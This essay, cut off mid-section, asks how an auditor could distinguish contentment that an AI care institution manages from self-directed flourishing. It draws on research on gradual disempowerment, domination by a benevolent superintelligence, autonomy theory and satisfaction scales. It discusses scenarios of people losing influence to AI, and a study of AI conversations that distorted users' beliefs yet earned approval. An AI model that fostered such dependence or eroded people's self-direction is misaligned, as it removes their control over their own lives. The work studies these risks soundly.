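# Measuring autonomy rather than satisfaction in people cared for by AI

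## The question an auditor of AI care would face

Measuring autonomy means finding out how far a person runs their life by their own values and decisions. Psychologists and researchers on ageing and disability have done this for decades, mostly with questionnaires and often among people who depend on others for daily care. Such measurements would have a further use if AI came to provide for large numbers of people whose work and votes nobody needs. A caring institution here means the AI system, or the combination of AIs and people, that provides for someone and shapes their surroundings. An outside auditor checking whether it treats people as it should would probably begin with life satisfaction, a person's own overall rating of how their life is going, but two people can give the same rating when only one of them is running their own life.

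Two hypothetical people, Ruth and Owen, both rate their lives 9 out of 10. The same caring institution houses them, feeds them and pays for their medicine. Ruth follows a routine that the institution designed from years of data on what pleases her: swimming at eight, choir on Tuesdays, lunch with three women it correctly predicted she would like, and lately a project cataloguing old seed packets. She has never turned anything down. Owen chose his own pursuits and has been less steady about them. He spent a year restoring a dinghy and gave up halfway, left a reading group after a quarrel, moved nearer the coast although the institution predicted he would regret it, and now teaches chess to children.

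As described, Ruth is a case of managed contentment, meaning satisfaction with a life whose course the caring institution sets. Owen comes closer to self-directed flourishing, meaning doing well in a life he directs by his own values, among real alternatives. But an examiner starts with only the two nines, and she has to find an audit signal, a measurement she can use to judge the institution, that differs between Ruth and Owen.

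The examiner could ask Ruth and Owen how free they feel, though Ruth might well answer "very", since nobody has ever refused her anything. She could ask who planned last Tuesday, or list what else each of them could have done that day. She could also count how often they have changed course. Owen has done so several times and Ruth never has, but this doesn't establish that Owen is more autonomous. Ruth may have had no reason to change course because the institution predicted her tastes correctly, and a man could drop five projects in a row that all came from a menu someone else had drawn up. The examiner most needs to know what would happen if Ruth wanted something the institution had not predicted, but Ruth's history can't show this because so far she never has.

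### Why institutions have needed people

Rulers and employers have seldom looked after people out of goodwill alone. A state that depends on taxes needs people to earn incomes, so it has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and avoid driving them abroad. Armies need recruits, firms need workers, who could strike or quit, and elected governments need votes. These needs give people leverage, even if they understand little about government. If life gets bad enough, they stop working, paying taxes, fighting or obeying, and whoever is in charge has to respond.

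Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term gradual disempowerment for what could happen as the need for people fades. They argue that people restrain large systems partly through deliberate controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without anyone planning it, because states and firms cannot run without human labour, taxes, military service and cooperation. If AI does the work instead, the unplanned restraint disappears. The deliberate controls also weaken, because a vote counts for less once the officials and soldiers who would have to act on it are no longer people who might refuse an order. This can happen without anyone seizing power, through a long series of replacements that each looked sensible at the time.

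Rentier states, which live on oil or mineral income and so depend less on their citizens, have been cited as a partial precedent for AI care. Some oil states have left most of their people poor, while others have given citizens housing, public jobs and free medicine but very little say. Norway, which was a settled democracy before it had oil, avoided both outcomes. So a government that needs its citizens less may still treat them generously, and the generous case is the hardest for an auditor to assess.

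*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or cripple civilisation, treats this as an endpoint separate from both extinction and collapse, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. To meet the paper's definition, people must also have lost any realistic means of regaining that influence, and dependence does not necessarily lead there. The last point matters to an examiner because Ruth and Owen depend on the institution for exactly the same things, so a measure of dependence would give them the same score, just as life satisfaction does.

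Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose their leverage contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the strikes, movements, political conflict and stubbornness that have redirected earlier technologies. He expects some of the biggest upheavals to come early, from people reacting to what they think AI is about to do. His objection is a good reason to treat the loss of leverage as only a possibility, but it is less reassuring once a caring institution is in place and doing its job well. Among the mechanisms Jedlička lists is reactance, the urge to push back when a freedom seems under threat, and someone in Ruth's position may feel no threat at all. He also lists attachment, which could make her less likely to resist.

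### Neglect and managed contentment

Suppose the institution let Ruth's flat go cold, cancelled the choir and took a week to answer when she was ill. A satisfaction survey would stand a good chance of catching this neglect. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, recommends satisfaction questions partly because the answers reflect the combined effect of events across many parts of a life, including hardship and discontent that economic figures miss. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were asking about life satisfaction in national household surveys. An auditor could use the same questions to detect neglect fairly reliably, though they might miss some because people get used to some kinds of hardship.

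The same guidelines treat survey answers as a complement to objective measures. They class a person's sense of autonomy under eudaimonia, the feeling that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile. Life satisfaction is a separate category, so a high life rating was not meant to substitute for a sense of autonomy.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for whole societies. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. In relative disempowerment, they may be better off materially than ever while their influence shrinks, and the prosperity hides the loss. In a single life, absolute disempowerment would look like neglect, and relative disempowerment could look like managed contentment.

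The idea is much older than AI. In *Democracy In America*, the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville, writing in 1840, tried to describe a kind of oppression that he thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit. Roman emperors, he wrote, had been brutal to a few but left most people's daily lives alone. He thought democratic nations had more to fear from a mild guardian power that would foresee people's needs, supply their pleasures and manage their main concerns. It would gladly work for their happiness, provided it remained "the sole agent and the only arbiter of that happiness". People would often come to see this arrangement as a benefit, so a satisfaction survey would find nothing wrong.

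Tocqueville also thought it more dangerous to take away people's freedom in small matters than in great ones, because small matters come up every day and people who don't control them lose the habit of deciding. He thought an occasional election would not make up for this, and that people who had stopped running their own affairs would be poor judges of who should run the country. He was forecasting without measurements and may have been wrong about which freedoms matter most, but his view is a useful hint about where to look. Ruth's examiner could not conclude much from the fact that she can vote, and should also look at how choir came to be on Tuesdays.

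Many people, perhaps including Ruth, like a steady routine and are happy to let someone competent arrange it. An auditor who marked down every contented person with a full calendar would make the opposite mistake and condemn good care. The audit must be able to find that Ruth's care is good as well as identify problems with it.

### Some vocabulary for measuring it

A construct is something a researcher wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as Ruth's autonomy. An indicator is something observable that stands in for the construct, such as how strongly she agrees, from 1 to 7, that she still decides how her day goes. Huang (2026), in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, studied people aged 60 and over in two Chinese cities where community care already uses sensors, wearable devices and automatic alerts. The construct was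 perceived autonomy, and the indicators in the survey were answers to four statements. Huang first interviewed 15 residents so that the questionnaire would use their own wording. One phrase from the interviews, "many things are no longer decided by me first", shaped the questions on whether the system was taking over people's decisions.

Reliability is consistency: if nothing in Ruth's life changes, her score should not jump about from one month to the next. Researchers often check a different sort of consistency, whether the items in a scale move together, with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

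α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest, the total score varies much more than it would if the items were unrelated, and alpha approaches 1. By convention, an alpha of 0.70 or higher is acceptable. Huang's autonomy scale had an alpha of 0.78 in an experiment and 0.92 in the survey. The experiment's scale for the system taking over decisions had an alpha of 0.695, just below that threshold.

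An indicator is valid if it tracks the construct it is meant to measure. Ruth could answer 7 every month for ten years, with perfect reliability, while the institution chose everything she did. One way to test validity is to change something that should affect the score and see whether the score changes. In Huang's experiment, 233 older people each read one of two descriptions of a care system. In one, the system mainly recorded and displayed information, and residents settled their care in discussion with staff. In the other, it monitored residents continuously, issued its own alerts and suggestions, and shaped the care that followed. Average perceived autonomy was 4.06 out of 7 for the first description and 3.66 for the second. So the scale responds to how care works, at least among people imagining it. Huang also found that answers about autonomy were distinct enough from answers about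 surveillance to pass the usual test.

All of these scores are self-reports. For an observer rating, a visitor might spend a day in Ruth's kitchen and note who proposes each activity and what happens when she says no. Self-report is the natural way to measure felt autonomy, which is how free and self-directed a person reports being. Measuring actual autonomy, which is the choices and control a person has as established by someone else, requires observers, records or tests. But a brisk, independent-minded visitor may give Ruth a low rating merely for liking routine, which is one reason to send two visitors and see whether they agree. Huang lists the reliance on self-report among the study's limitations and suggests adding usage logs, records of how people respond to alerts, and the choices they make after the system has recommended something.

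*ComBodied Agents* (2026), a design proposal for personal AI agents, includes both sorts of evidence in its list of things to check. The list covers the user's own sense of control, as well as whether alternatives are available, whether the agent asks before consequential actions, and whether it accepts a refusal. The proposal advises against combining these into a single score and says that, in high-stakes settings, a good average should not make up for a severe failure on autonomy or consent. That seems right for an audit too, since an institution that offers Ruth forty kinds of breakfast but will not let her move house should not be rated fairly good.

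### Borrowing the evidence

No one yet lives wholly under AI care, so all the evidence about how to audit it comes from other settings. Much of it comes from care homes, where researchers have compared how much control residents feel they have with how much they actually have. Surveys in disability services record who decides where a person lives and with whom. General population surveys show what affects life satisfaction and what does not. The newest evidence comes from current users of AI systems.

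Some of that material already shows that users can approve of conversations that may undermine their self-direction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for exchanges that could leave users with distorted beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

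A thumbs-up rates a single exchange rather than the user's life as a whole, and only some users give one. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a real and lasting wish to defer. They could mostly measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what the person did afterwards. Ruth's examiner would face the same limit if she had only the institution's logs.

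Smaller studies point the same way. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that chatbot users rated their satisfaction 0.72 standard deviations higher than their sense of control, a medium-to-large gap. The suggested explanation is that users can correct a chatbot, but it does not reliably keep to the corrections. The gap is hard to interpret exactly because a 5 for satisfaction need not mean the same as a 5 for control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study by researchers at Google and its unit Jigsaw, followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. These users consistently linked sustained use to gains in agency, meaning their capacity to shape their future by acting. The researchers warn that this feeling may not lead to material effects or lasting capacity. Felt control can therefore be lower than satisfaction in one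 setting and perhaps higher than real control in another, so an auditor cannot correct for the difference by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Borrowed evidence of this kind can show that satisfaction and control do diverge in real people, and whether a particular questionnaire can detect it. It cannot show how common managed contentment would be under AI care, or how it would develop over a lifetime. A chatbot user can close the window, and most care-home residents spent decades making their own decisions before they moved in. Many residents also still have relatives who visit and notice things. Huang surveyed participants, all from well-equipped urban areas, only once, so the survey could not show whether people adapt to algorithmic care, come to depend on it or turn against it.

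A measure's failures in ordinary care homes probably carry over to AI care better than its successes. If a satisfaction score misses a lack of control in a home where busy staff guess at what residents want, it is unlikely to do better where an AI guesses far more accurately. A measure that works in the home may still fail under AI care, where a lack of control would be harder to detect. One reason, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that disempowerment is hard to measure without an outside point of reference. An inspector today can compare a resident's life with the one she led before, or with that of her neighbour across the road. If she and everyone else on her street had grown up under a caring institution, the auditor would have to find another comparison.

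## What separates managed contentment from self-directed flourishing

Before the examiner can look for another comparison, she needs to know what would count as a difference between Ruth and Owen. Philosophers have proposed many requirements for a self-directed life, and four conditions cover most of them:

- Endorsement: on reflection, and knowing roughly how their life came to be as it is, the person approves of it.
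- Decision: the person makes the choices that set the course of their life, or has knowingly handed them to someone else and can take them back.
- Alternatives: the person could in fact live differently, in ways that matter to them, at a price they could bear.
- Security: the person's freedom would survive a change of mind by the caring institution, because someone could stop it from taking that freedom away.

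Self-directed flourishing requires all four conditions. Managed contentment fails on decision, because the person never knowingly asked the institution to set the course. Ruth's case would no longer be managed contentment if she had asked the institution years ago to plan her weeks because she hates doing it, and could still end the arrangement. Spending all day choosing among options that didn't differ in any way she cared about would not change her category. Many cases fall between the two states. Owen decides for himself among real alternatives, but if the institution could withdraw them at any time and nobody could prevent it, he fails on security, and his life is self-directed only as long as the institution allows.

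Theories of autonomy disagree about how many of these conditions it requires. Cossette-Lefebvre (2024), in *Equal Societies, Autonomous Lives*, sorts the theories into three groups. Procedural theories require something like endorsement on reflection. Weakly substantive theories add attitudes such as self-respect. Externalist theories also require an adequate range of external options. The security condition comes instead from republican political thought, which holds that people are free only if they have what *Digital Domination* (2025) calls "antipower", a reciprocal power over whoever governs their lives.

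### Independence, agency, control and competence

Researchers often confuse autonomy with similar ideas. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction from 1990 to 2022 in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* They found that authors used "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, for anything from the feeling of having caused an event to living by one's own values, and that few gave a specific definition. An examiner who borrowed a questionnaire from that literature could easily measure the wrong thing.

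Autonomy differs from independence, which means managing without help. A man who cannot button his shirt may still decide which shirt to wear. In psychology, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory likewise treats relying on others as compatible with autonomy. Agency is closer to autonomy, but a person can act very effectively towards goals that somebody else instilled in them. Cossette-Lefebvre notes that agency usually covers planning, weighing options and self-control, while autonomy requires more.

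Control is power over a particular outcome, and people can have a lot of it over small things. Ruth might be able to set the exact light and temperature in her flat without ever having had a say in living there.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide self-governance into competence, the skill to do something well, and authenticity, which means that a person's motives and values are really their own. But they don't think every lost skill matters. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with an AI's help.

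### Five hard cases

The conditions come apart in cases that philosophers have argued over for a long time, and in a few that are becoming ordinary.

| Case | Endorsement | Decision | Alternatives | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine, for life | Yes, but of a life that isn't happening | Only on entering | None inside | No |
| Contented slave | Yes | No | No | No |
| Monk under a vow of obedience | Yes | Yes, by delegation | Yes, if he can leave | Yes, if others can restrain the abbot |
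| AI-run finances | Yes | Yes, while she can judge and dismiss the AI | Yes, though they may shrink | Depends on the provider and the law |
| Person with dementia | Of single days, perhaps not of the whole | In part | Only those the person can grasp | Depends on relatives and the law |

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that stimulates the brain so that a person floating in a tank feels they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose their experiences from a library compiled from other people's lives, and once inside they forget that they are in a tank. In the 1974 version, they come out every two years, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose the next two years. In the 1989 version, they enter for life. This change makes a large difference to the decision condition, because a customer who comes out every two years can reconsider with full knowledge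 of the arrangement, while one who enters for life decides once and then forgets having decided.

Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things and not merely experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made world. The first reason hardly counts against Ruth's life, since she really swims and her friends really exist. But Nozick went on to imagine better machines, including one that would produce in the real world any result its user would have produced. He was still disturbed by their "living of our lives for us", and that complaint does apply to Ruth. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, points out that a machine could also offer apparent options and let the user choose among them. The user would then exercise a kind of free will, though none of the options would be real.

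The contented slave approves of his life, and his master may give him plenty of latitude. Walsh's *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* describes a related paradox, the willing slave, and its feminist counterpart, the deferential housewife. The puzzle is how a theory of choice should handle "the choice not to choose". Substantive theorists look at what the person accepted, while procedural theorists look at how he came to accept it and may conclude that a slave who has thought hard about his position and accepts it is autonomous. The philosopher Marina Oshana takes an externalist view in *Personal Autonomy in Society*. According to her publisher, Routledge, she denies that controlling one's motives and being free to act on one's will are enough for control over one's life.

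Cossette-Lefebvre reports an example that helps explain why people's intuitions divide here. Many Jehovah's Witnesses in Nazi concentration camps continued to live by their religious convictions. They remained agents and were in some sense autonomous, but calling them fully autonomous would ignore what their captors had taken from them. It also helps to distinguish a choice from the life it leads to, since a man could autonomously choose, after careful thought, to sell himself into slavery and then have almost no autonomy left.

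A monk who vows obedience gives up many of the same decisions as the willing slave. If he joined as an adult, knew the rules, and is legally free to leave, he meets the decision condition by delegation. He also has an alternative, even if leaving would mean losing his home and most of his friends. He could also cite Rousseau's definition of moral freedom, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself". People disagree about how much someone can stand to lose by leaving before it stops being a real alternative, and about whether a promise made at 25 should bind a man of 60.

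The monk might also reject the question. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* argues that theories built around self-government cannot make sense of the participants in Egypt's Women's Mosque Movement, whose ideal is to perfect their moral capacity. An examiner could score such a woman on all four conditions and still miss what she thinks her life is about. The audit can show whether she is free to live as she does, but not whether freedom is the most important thing in her life.

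A woman who gladly lets an AI run her finances is the easiest of the five to approve of. Buijsman and colleagues accept that depending on technology for one task often makes a person more autonomous in pursuing larger goals, and somebody who never thinks about her pension may have more time for her garden. They worry more about people gradually losing control of their decisions and values. AI systems usually give no clear signal when they are likely to fail, so users struggle to tell when to stop trusting them. Skills also fade. In one study they cite, finance professionals who relied more on AI reported knowing less about their customers' data and about how to do the work unaided. An amateur would probably find it harder to notice a mistake.

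She therefore delegates knowingly only while she can say what she handed over, has some way to tell whether it is going well, and could take it back. She might also hand over more with time. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes how legislatures might hand one area after another to a highly capable AI, each time by a proper vote and because it had done well with the previous one, until they had little left to govern. Someone could do the same with her money, then her diet, then her friendships. Ruth may have reached her present life this way. If so, the examiner would find that she had decided sensibly about each part of it without ever deciding on the whole.

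The case of the person with dementia is harder. Suppose a retired teacher enjoys most of her days in a care home but asks every evening to go back to a house she sold. Her enjoyment is good evidence that the days suit her, but she can no longer assess the arrangement as a whole, so endorsement on reflection is missing or comes and goes. She can still decide what to eat and whether to go outside, and a carer who holds up two jumpers may give her more of a choice than a full wardrobe would. For larger matters, some people would follow the wishes she expressed while she was well, since she formed them with full understanding. Others would give priority to what she wants and enjoys now, especially if she now enjoys something she once dreaded. The four conditions don't settle that dispute, but they do suggest giving security extra weight in her case, because she depends on somebody else to object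 for her.

### Whether contentment is enough

Hedonists about well-being would question the whole exercise. They hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it, so if Ruth's days are as pleasant as Owen's, her life is going as well as his, or perhaps better, since she has had no quarrels and no half-finished dinghy. Bramble explains that the view appeals to people who feel that something cannot be good or bad for a person if it never affects their experience.

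Nozick's experience machine is the standard objection to hedonism. Bramble reconstructs it with two premises, that entering the machine would not be best for a person and that hedonism implies it would be. If both are true, hedonism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites two studies in which most people refused the machine: 84% in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, who used Nozick's 1974 version, and 71% in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, who used a shorter one.

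These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Weijers judged that 34% of those who refused had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. The other refusals still amount to about 55 for every 100 participants. Status quo bias may explain some of these, because many people who are asked to imagine that they are already in a machine say they would not leave. Bramble replies that Nozick's argument depends on whether entering seems best for someone, not on what people would choose, and even some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism have admitted that it doesn't seem so to them.

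Hedonists have also tried to explain that intuition away. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who valued honesty and real accomplishment were more likely to survive, and passed the attitude on whether or not it was correct. Matthew Silverstein suggests that people come to want contact with reality because the desire tends to make them happy. Bramble asks how such desires would produce a belief about what is good for people in general, and which intuitions about well-being couldn't be explained away in the same way. These questions seem a fair challenge to both explanations, though they don't refute them.

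Another hedonist, Fred Feldman, has described a version of the theory in which pleasure counts for more when it is about something true. This would lower the value of the life in the tank but barely change the value of Ruth's, because her choir exists. It would discount only the pleasure she takes in having chosen the choir herself, if she wrongly believes she did.

So the experience machine does not refute a hedonist who thinks Ruth is fine. But a hedonist examiner would still have practical reasons to check most of the four conditions. A pleasant life that depends on the institution's goodwill could end if that goodwill does, and alternatives are useful if the institution's predictions about Ruth are wrong. The main disagreement is over whether Ruth's life would lack anything if the institution predicted perfectly and stayed kind forever. The hedonist would say no, while Nozick would object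 that she isn't living her own life.

### Whether a kind AI would still be a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, one of Apple's founders, has said he would welcome being "taken care of all the time". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this future would be a disaster however kind the AI was. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, sets out the argument in steps, which shorten to these:

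1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us, because it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. So we should not want such an AI to exist.

The idea of domination comes from Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary defender of republican freedom. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices otherwise open to the other. Interference is arbitrary if the person subject to it has no control over it, even if it is neither random nor cruel. Pettit compares the dominated person to a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack, so that it goes where it likes only because the rider doesn't mind.

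Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". Free citizens can look each other in the eye without deference, since they know that nobody has arbitrary power over them. Sparrow thinks people could never relate to a superintelligence this way and would have reason to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners. The test would be less useful to an examiner than it sounds, because it relies on people correctly sensing whether anyone has such power over them. Ruth might pass because she has never had cause to fear the institution, even though she has no power over it.

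Sparrow grants that an AI truly unable to act against people's interests would leave them free rather than dominated, but distinguishes this inability from a promise. An AI that merely never wants to harm people would still be able to if it wanted to, so people would depend on its goodwill unless it were incapable of wanting to harm them. Sparrow doubts that something with such limits built in would still count as an agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing the AI's motives would also make permanent any mistake it had made about what people's interests are.

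Luck answers the point about agency well. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks they have less agency as a result. But this doesn't address the doubt about whether anyone could build such an AI. Luck also observes that the same premises imply people should not want God to exist, even a perfectly good God, and argues that people should want as much freedom as possible while still allowing interference for the right reasons.

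To support this, Luck imagines a future in which humanity, made rich and decadent by AI, sets out to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that cannot act against human interests would let this happen, while one that can would intervene. The second outcome is plainly better. However, the story concerns people who are about to harm others. Ruth's choir harms nobody, so the story tells us little about whether an institution may set the course of her life.

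Luck's other example, taken from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, is closer to care. Parents cannot raise children well without some unchecked power over them, so Gheaus asks for the least dominating arrangement that still allows good care. This seems a reasonable standard for the retired teacher with dementia too. Luck warns against applying it directly to competent adults and is not confident that a superintelligent AI would deserve such power.

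Rost sees a problem with the security condition. People dominated by an ordinary institution can reform it by changing its mandate or replacing its officials. When the domination comes from a vast gap in ability, it is not obvious what they could reform, and a right to overrule the AI is of little use if nobody could exercise it in practice. Rost thinks it is unclear what it means to contest a decision made by something so much more capable, and calls for new theory to answer that question.

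If Sparrow is right about superintelligent care, Ruth and Owen both fail the security condition for the same reason, so the condition describes the institution and doesn't distinguish between them. Security would still be worth checking, because domination comes in degrees and a caring institution need not be superintelligent. Rost notes that central banks can safely be independent partly because legislators can change their mandates and occasionally do. An examiner could ask who can overrule the caring institution, whether they have ever done so, and whether it complied.

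### Who may say that someone lacks autonomy

The conditions on alternatives and security make autonomy depend on things outside the person, which worries the feminist philosopher Serene Khader. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), she examines theories that treat decent social conditions as part of autonomy itself, not merely as a help towards it. On these theories, if two housewives came to accept a submissive role by the same reasoning, the one whose society offered no way out would be less autonomous.

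Khader objects to defining autonomy so that oppressed people lack it. Autonomy is the usual reason for not forcing people to live as others think best. If oppressed people lack it by definition, that protection is weakest for those who most need it, and people with more power gain a reason to decide for them. An intervention could even count as increasing their autonomy by giving them options they did not want.

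Her main example is Lydia, an attorney and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, dresses expensively and stays agreeable at work because colleagues would otherwise see her as less competent or as hostile. These may be her best options, but they do nothing to change the unfair expectations and may reinforce them. If she has come to enjoy these habits, a reformer who stopped them for the sake of her autonomy would take away something she cares about. A definition that counted her new options as compensation would hide that loss.

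Defenders of the demanding theories have several replies. Oshana says that oppressed people have less autonomy because of their circumstances, not because of how autonomy is defined, though she also accepts that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary. Natalie Stoljar says that people need the freedom to do otherwise, but that nobody has to make them use it. Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into self-governance, self-authorisation and self-determination. She counts opportunities as part of self-determination, so providing them need not override anyone's will.

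Khader answers that these replies still need a reason why self-governance should take priority when it conflicts with opportunity, and that any good reason would show that self-governance is the core of autonomy after all. She thinks it would be simpler to call opportunities "opportunities" rather than part of autonomy. She imagines a girl whom sexism has excluded from an advanced mathematics class, but who ends up in it because she walks into the wrong room. A theory that counts opportunities as part of autonomy would have to say that the girl had exercised her autonomy.

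An audit can accommodate most of this and keep all four conditions. Endorsement and decision concern how a person governs her own life, while alternatives and security concern what the institution has left open to her, so a failure in either of the last two is a finding against the institution. Cossette-Lefebvre defends externalist theories in a similar way, arguing that they identify the conditions a society should guarantee and are not meant for grading individual decisions. On this view, one can respect a person's choice of a subordinate life and still criticise the arrangements around it.

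A caring institution that learned of Ruth's low score might cancel her choir and send her out to find something else for the sake of her autonomy, but it would then be making another decision for her. If the score instead counted against the institution, the remedy would be to make other ways of living available to her and tell her about them, and she could keep singing on Tuesdays if she liked.

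## Why high life satisfaction cannot certify good care

An auditor could collect ratings like Ruth's and Owen's from a whole city within weeks. She would probably use either the five-statement Satisfaction With Life Scale or a single question that people answer with a number from 0 to 10.

Ed Diener and three other psychologists published the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985. On the form in Diener's *The Satisfaction with Life Scale*, people rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 5 to 35. Two of the statements are "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". The other three cover the conditions of a person's life, their general satisfaction, and whether they have got the important things they wanted. Good Medicine's *Understanding SWLS scores* describes people who score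 30 or more as loving their lives, and adds that they need not be complacent, since growth and challenge may be part of why they are satisfied. That could describe Owen, but Ruth could easily reach the same total, because none of the five statements is about who arranged the person's life.

In the best-known 0-to-10 question, people picture a ladder with "the best possible life for you" at the top and the worst at the bottom, then name the step they are on. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of how researchers analyse such answers, lists this wording alongside many plainer questions about how satisfied people are with their lives. The OECD prefers numbered scales with labels only at the two ends, partly because phrases like "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently.

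A nine is a common answer. *The econometrics of happiness* (2018) reports that in wealthy countries the most frequent answer can be as high as 8, with a standard deviation as small as 1.5 steps. That leaves little room at the top of the scale for differences to show. If the institution gave Ruth real alternatives and she loved them, her rating could rise by only one step.

Satisfaction questions do some things well. People judge their lives by their own standards, so no expert has to decide what a good life contains. The OECD also treats the answers as an early warning because they correlate strongly with later health, later success in education and work, and how people vote. Some statistics offices asked these questions every quarter during the pandemic and the rise in living costs, so they could follow the effects as they happened. An auditor who did the same would probably notice within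 months if care in one district got much worse. The OECD accepts answers only from the person concerned, so she could not let the institution answer for anyone. The retired teacher with dementia would have no score on days when she couldn't follow the question.

So the auditor has good reason to ask about satisfaction, but a high average would not prove that people were running their own lives.

### Wants that shrink to fit

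An adaptive preference is a want or expectation that has shrunk to fit what is available. In 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster described one form of it with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought this happened without the person noticing, as a way of easing the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Elster charged that such preferences are not autonomous, and Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, credits that charge with starting much of the later criticism.

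The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against happiness as a measure of welfare. He wrote that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still be happy if she has learned to have "realistic" desires and to take pleasure in small mercies. Martha Nussbaum, who like Sen judges people's welfare by what they are able to do and be, was concerned with preferences deformed by injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit. Khader proposed a stricter test in 2011. On her definition, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would probably not have formed in better ones.

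These accounts fit Ruth badly. She has never wanted something and failed to get it, so she has no sour grapes in Elster's sense. She isn't deprived, unlike the people in Sen's examples. Swimming and singing are consistent with basic flourishing, so her preferences pass Khader's test too. Nussbaum's "unreflective habit" comes closest. The theorists had poverty and oppression in mind, but in a comfortable life under care, a person's wants may never grow beyond what the institution offers. An auditor would find that harder to detect than sour grapes, because Ruth would have no earlier, larger ambition to compare with her present one.

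Some evidence suggests that circumstances shape what people want. Robeyns describes research by Tania Burchardt on a cohort of British people born in 1970, whose aspirations varied with their social background and experience. Among sixteen-year-olds who could all have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. An observer who saw only that they all had the option would have attributed the difference to their preferences.

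Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, used ten years of British survey data to compare people who had the same income but different income histories. Over the longer periods, people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied with their finances than those whose incomes had stayed level, while those whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. Year on year, people whose incomes had just risen were also less satisfied, but the long-run pattern suggests that people get used to gains more readily than to losses. If control over one's life works like income, which nobody has shown, a satisfaction survey might detect a sudden loss of control for years afterwards, but it would be much less likely to detect that people had never had control.

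Clark, Diener and colleagues followed Germans through twenty waves of a survey and could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, but they found little sign that men adapted to unemployment. This suggests that satisfaction scores might go on reflecting the loss of a job in a future where nobody needs people's work. However, unemployed men in Germany usually had less money than before and lived among people who still had jobs, neither of which would be true of Ruth.

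Critics also doubt that adaptive preferences are as common as theorists suppose. The development scholar David Clark concluded in 2009 that the evidence gave the argument only limited support and was often hard to interpret. Khader notes that outsiders looking for such preferences sometimes mistake an external constraint for a state of mind, misread a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture. It can also be sensible to fit one's desires to what is possible, and nobody has wronged a woman of eighty just because she no longer wants to run marathons.

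Reports about health can be checked more directly, because a doctor can measure what a person reports. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports of disease with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so much of that gap may reflect missed diagnoses rather than lowered expectations. Self-ratings of overall health predict mortality fairly well. *‘In general, how do you feel today?’* presents Sen's view that poor people's reports of their health are misleading, and the reply that these reports are valuable in themselves because people act on how healthy they feel.

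That reply is fair, and it holds for life satisfaction too. Ruth's score of nine is good evidence of how her life seems to her. But no instrument measures autonomy the way a cuff measures blood pressure, although some care surveys include questions that flag lowered expectations.

### What people mean by a nine

Even if Ruth's wants never changed, her rating could still rise because she had begun to use the numbers differently. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, calls it scale norming when people answer the same question with qualitatively different scales from one survey to the next.

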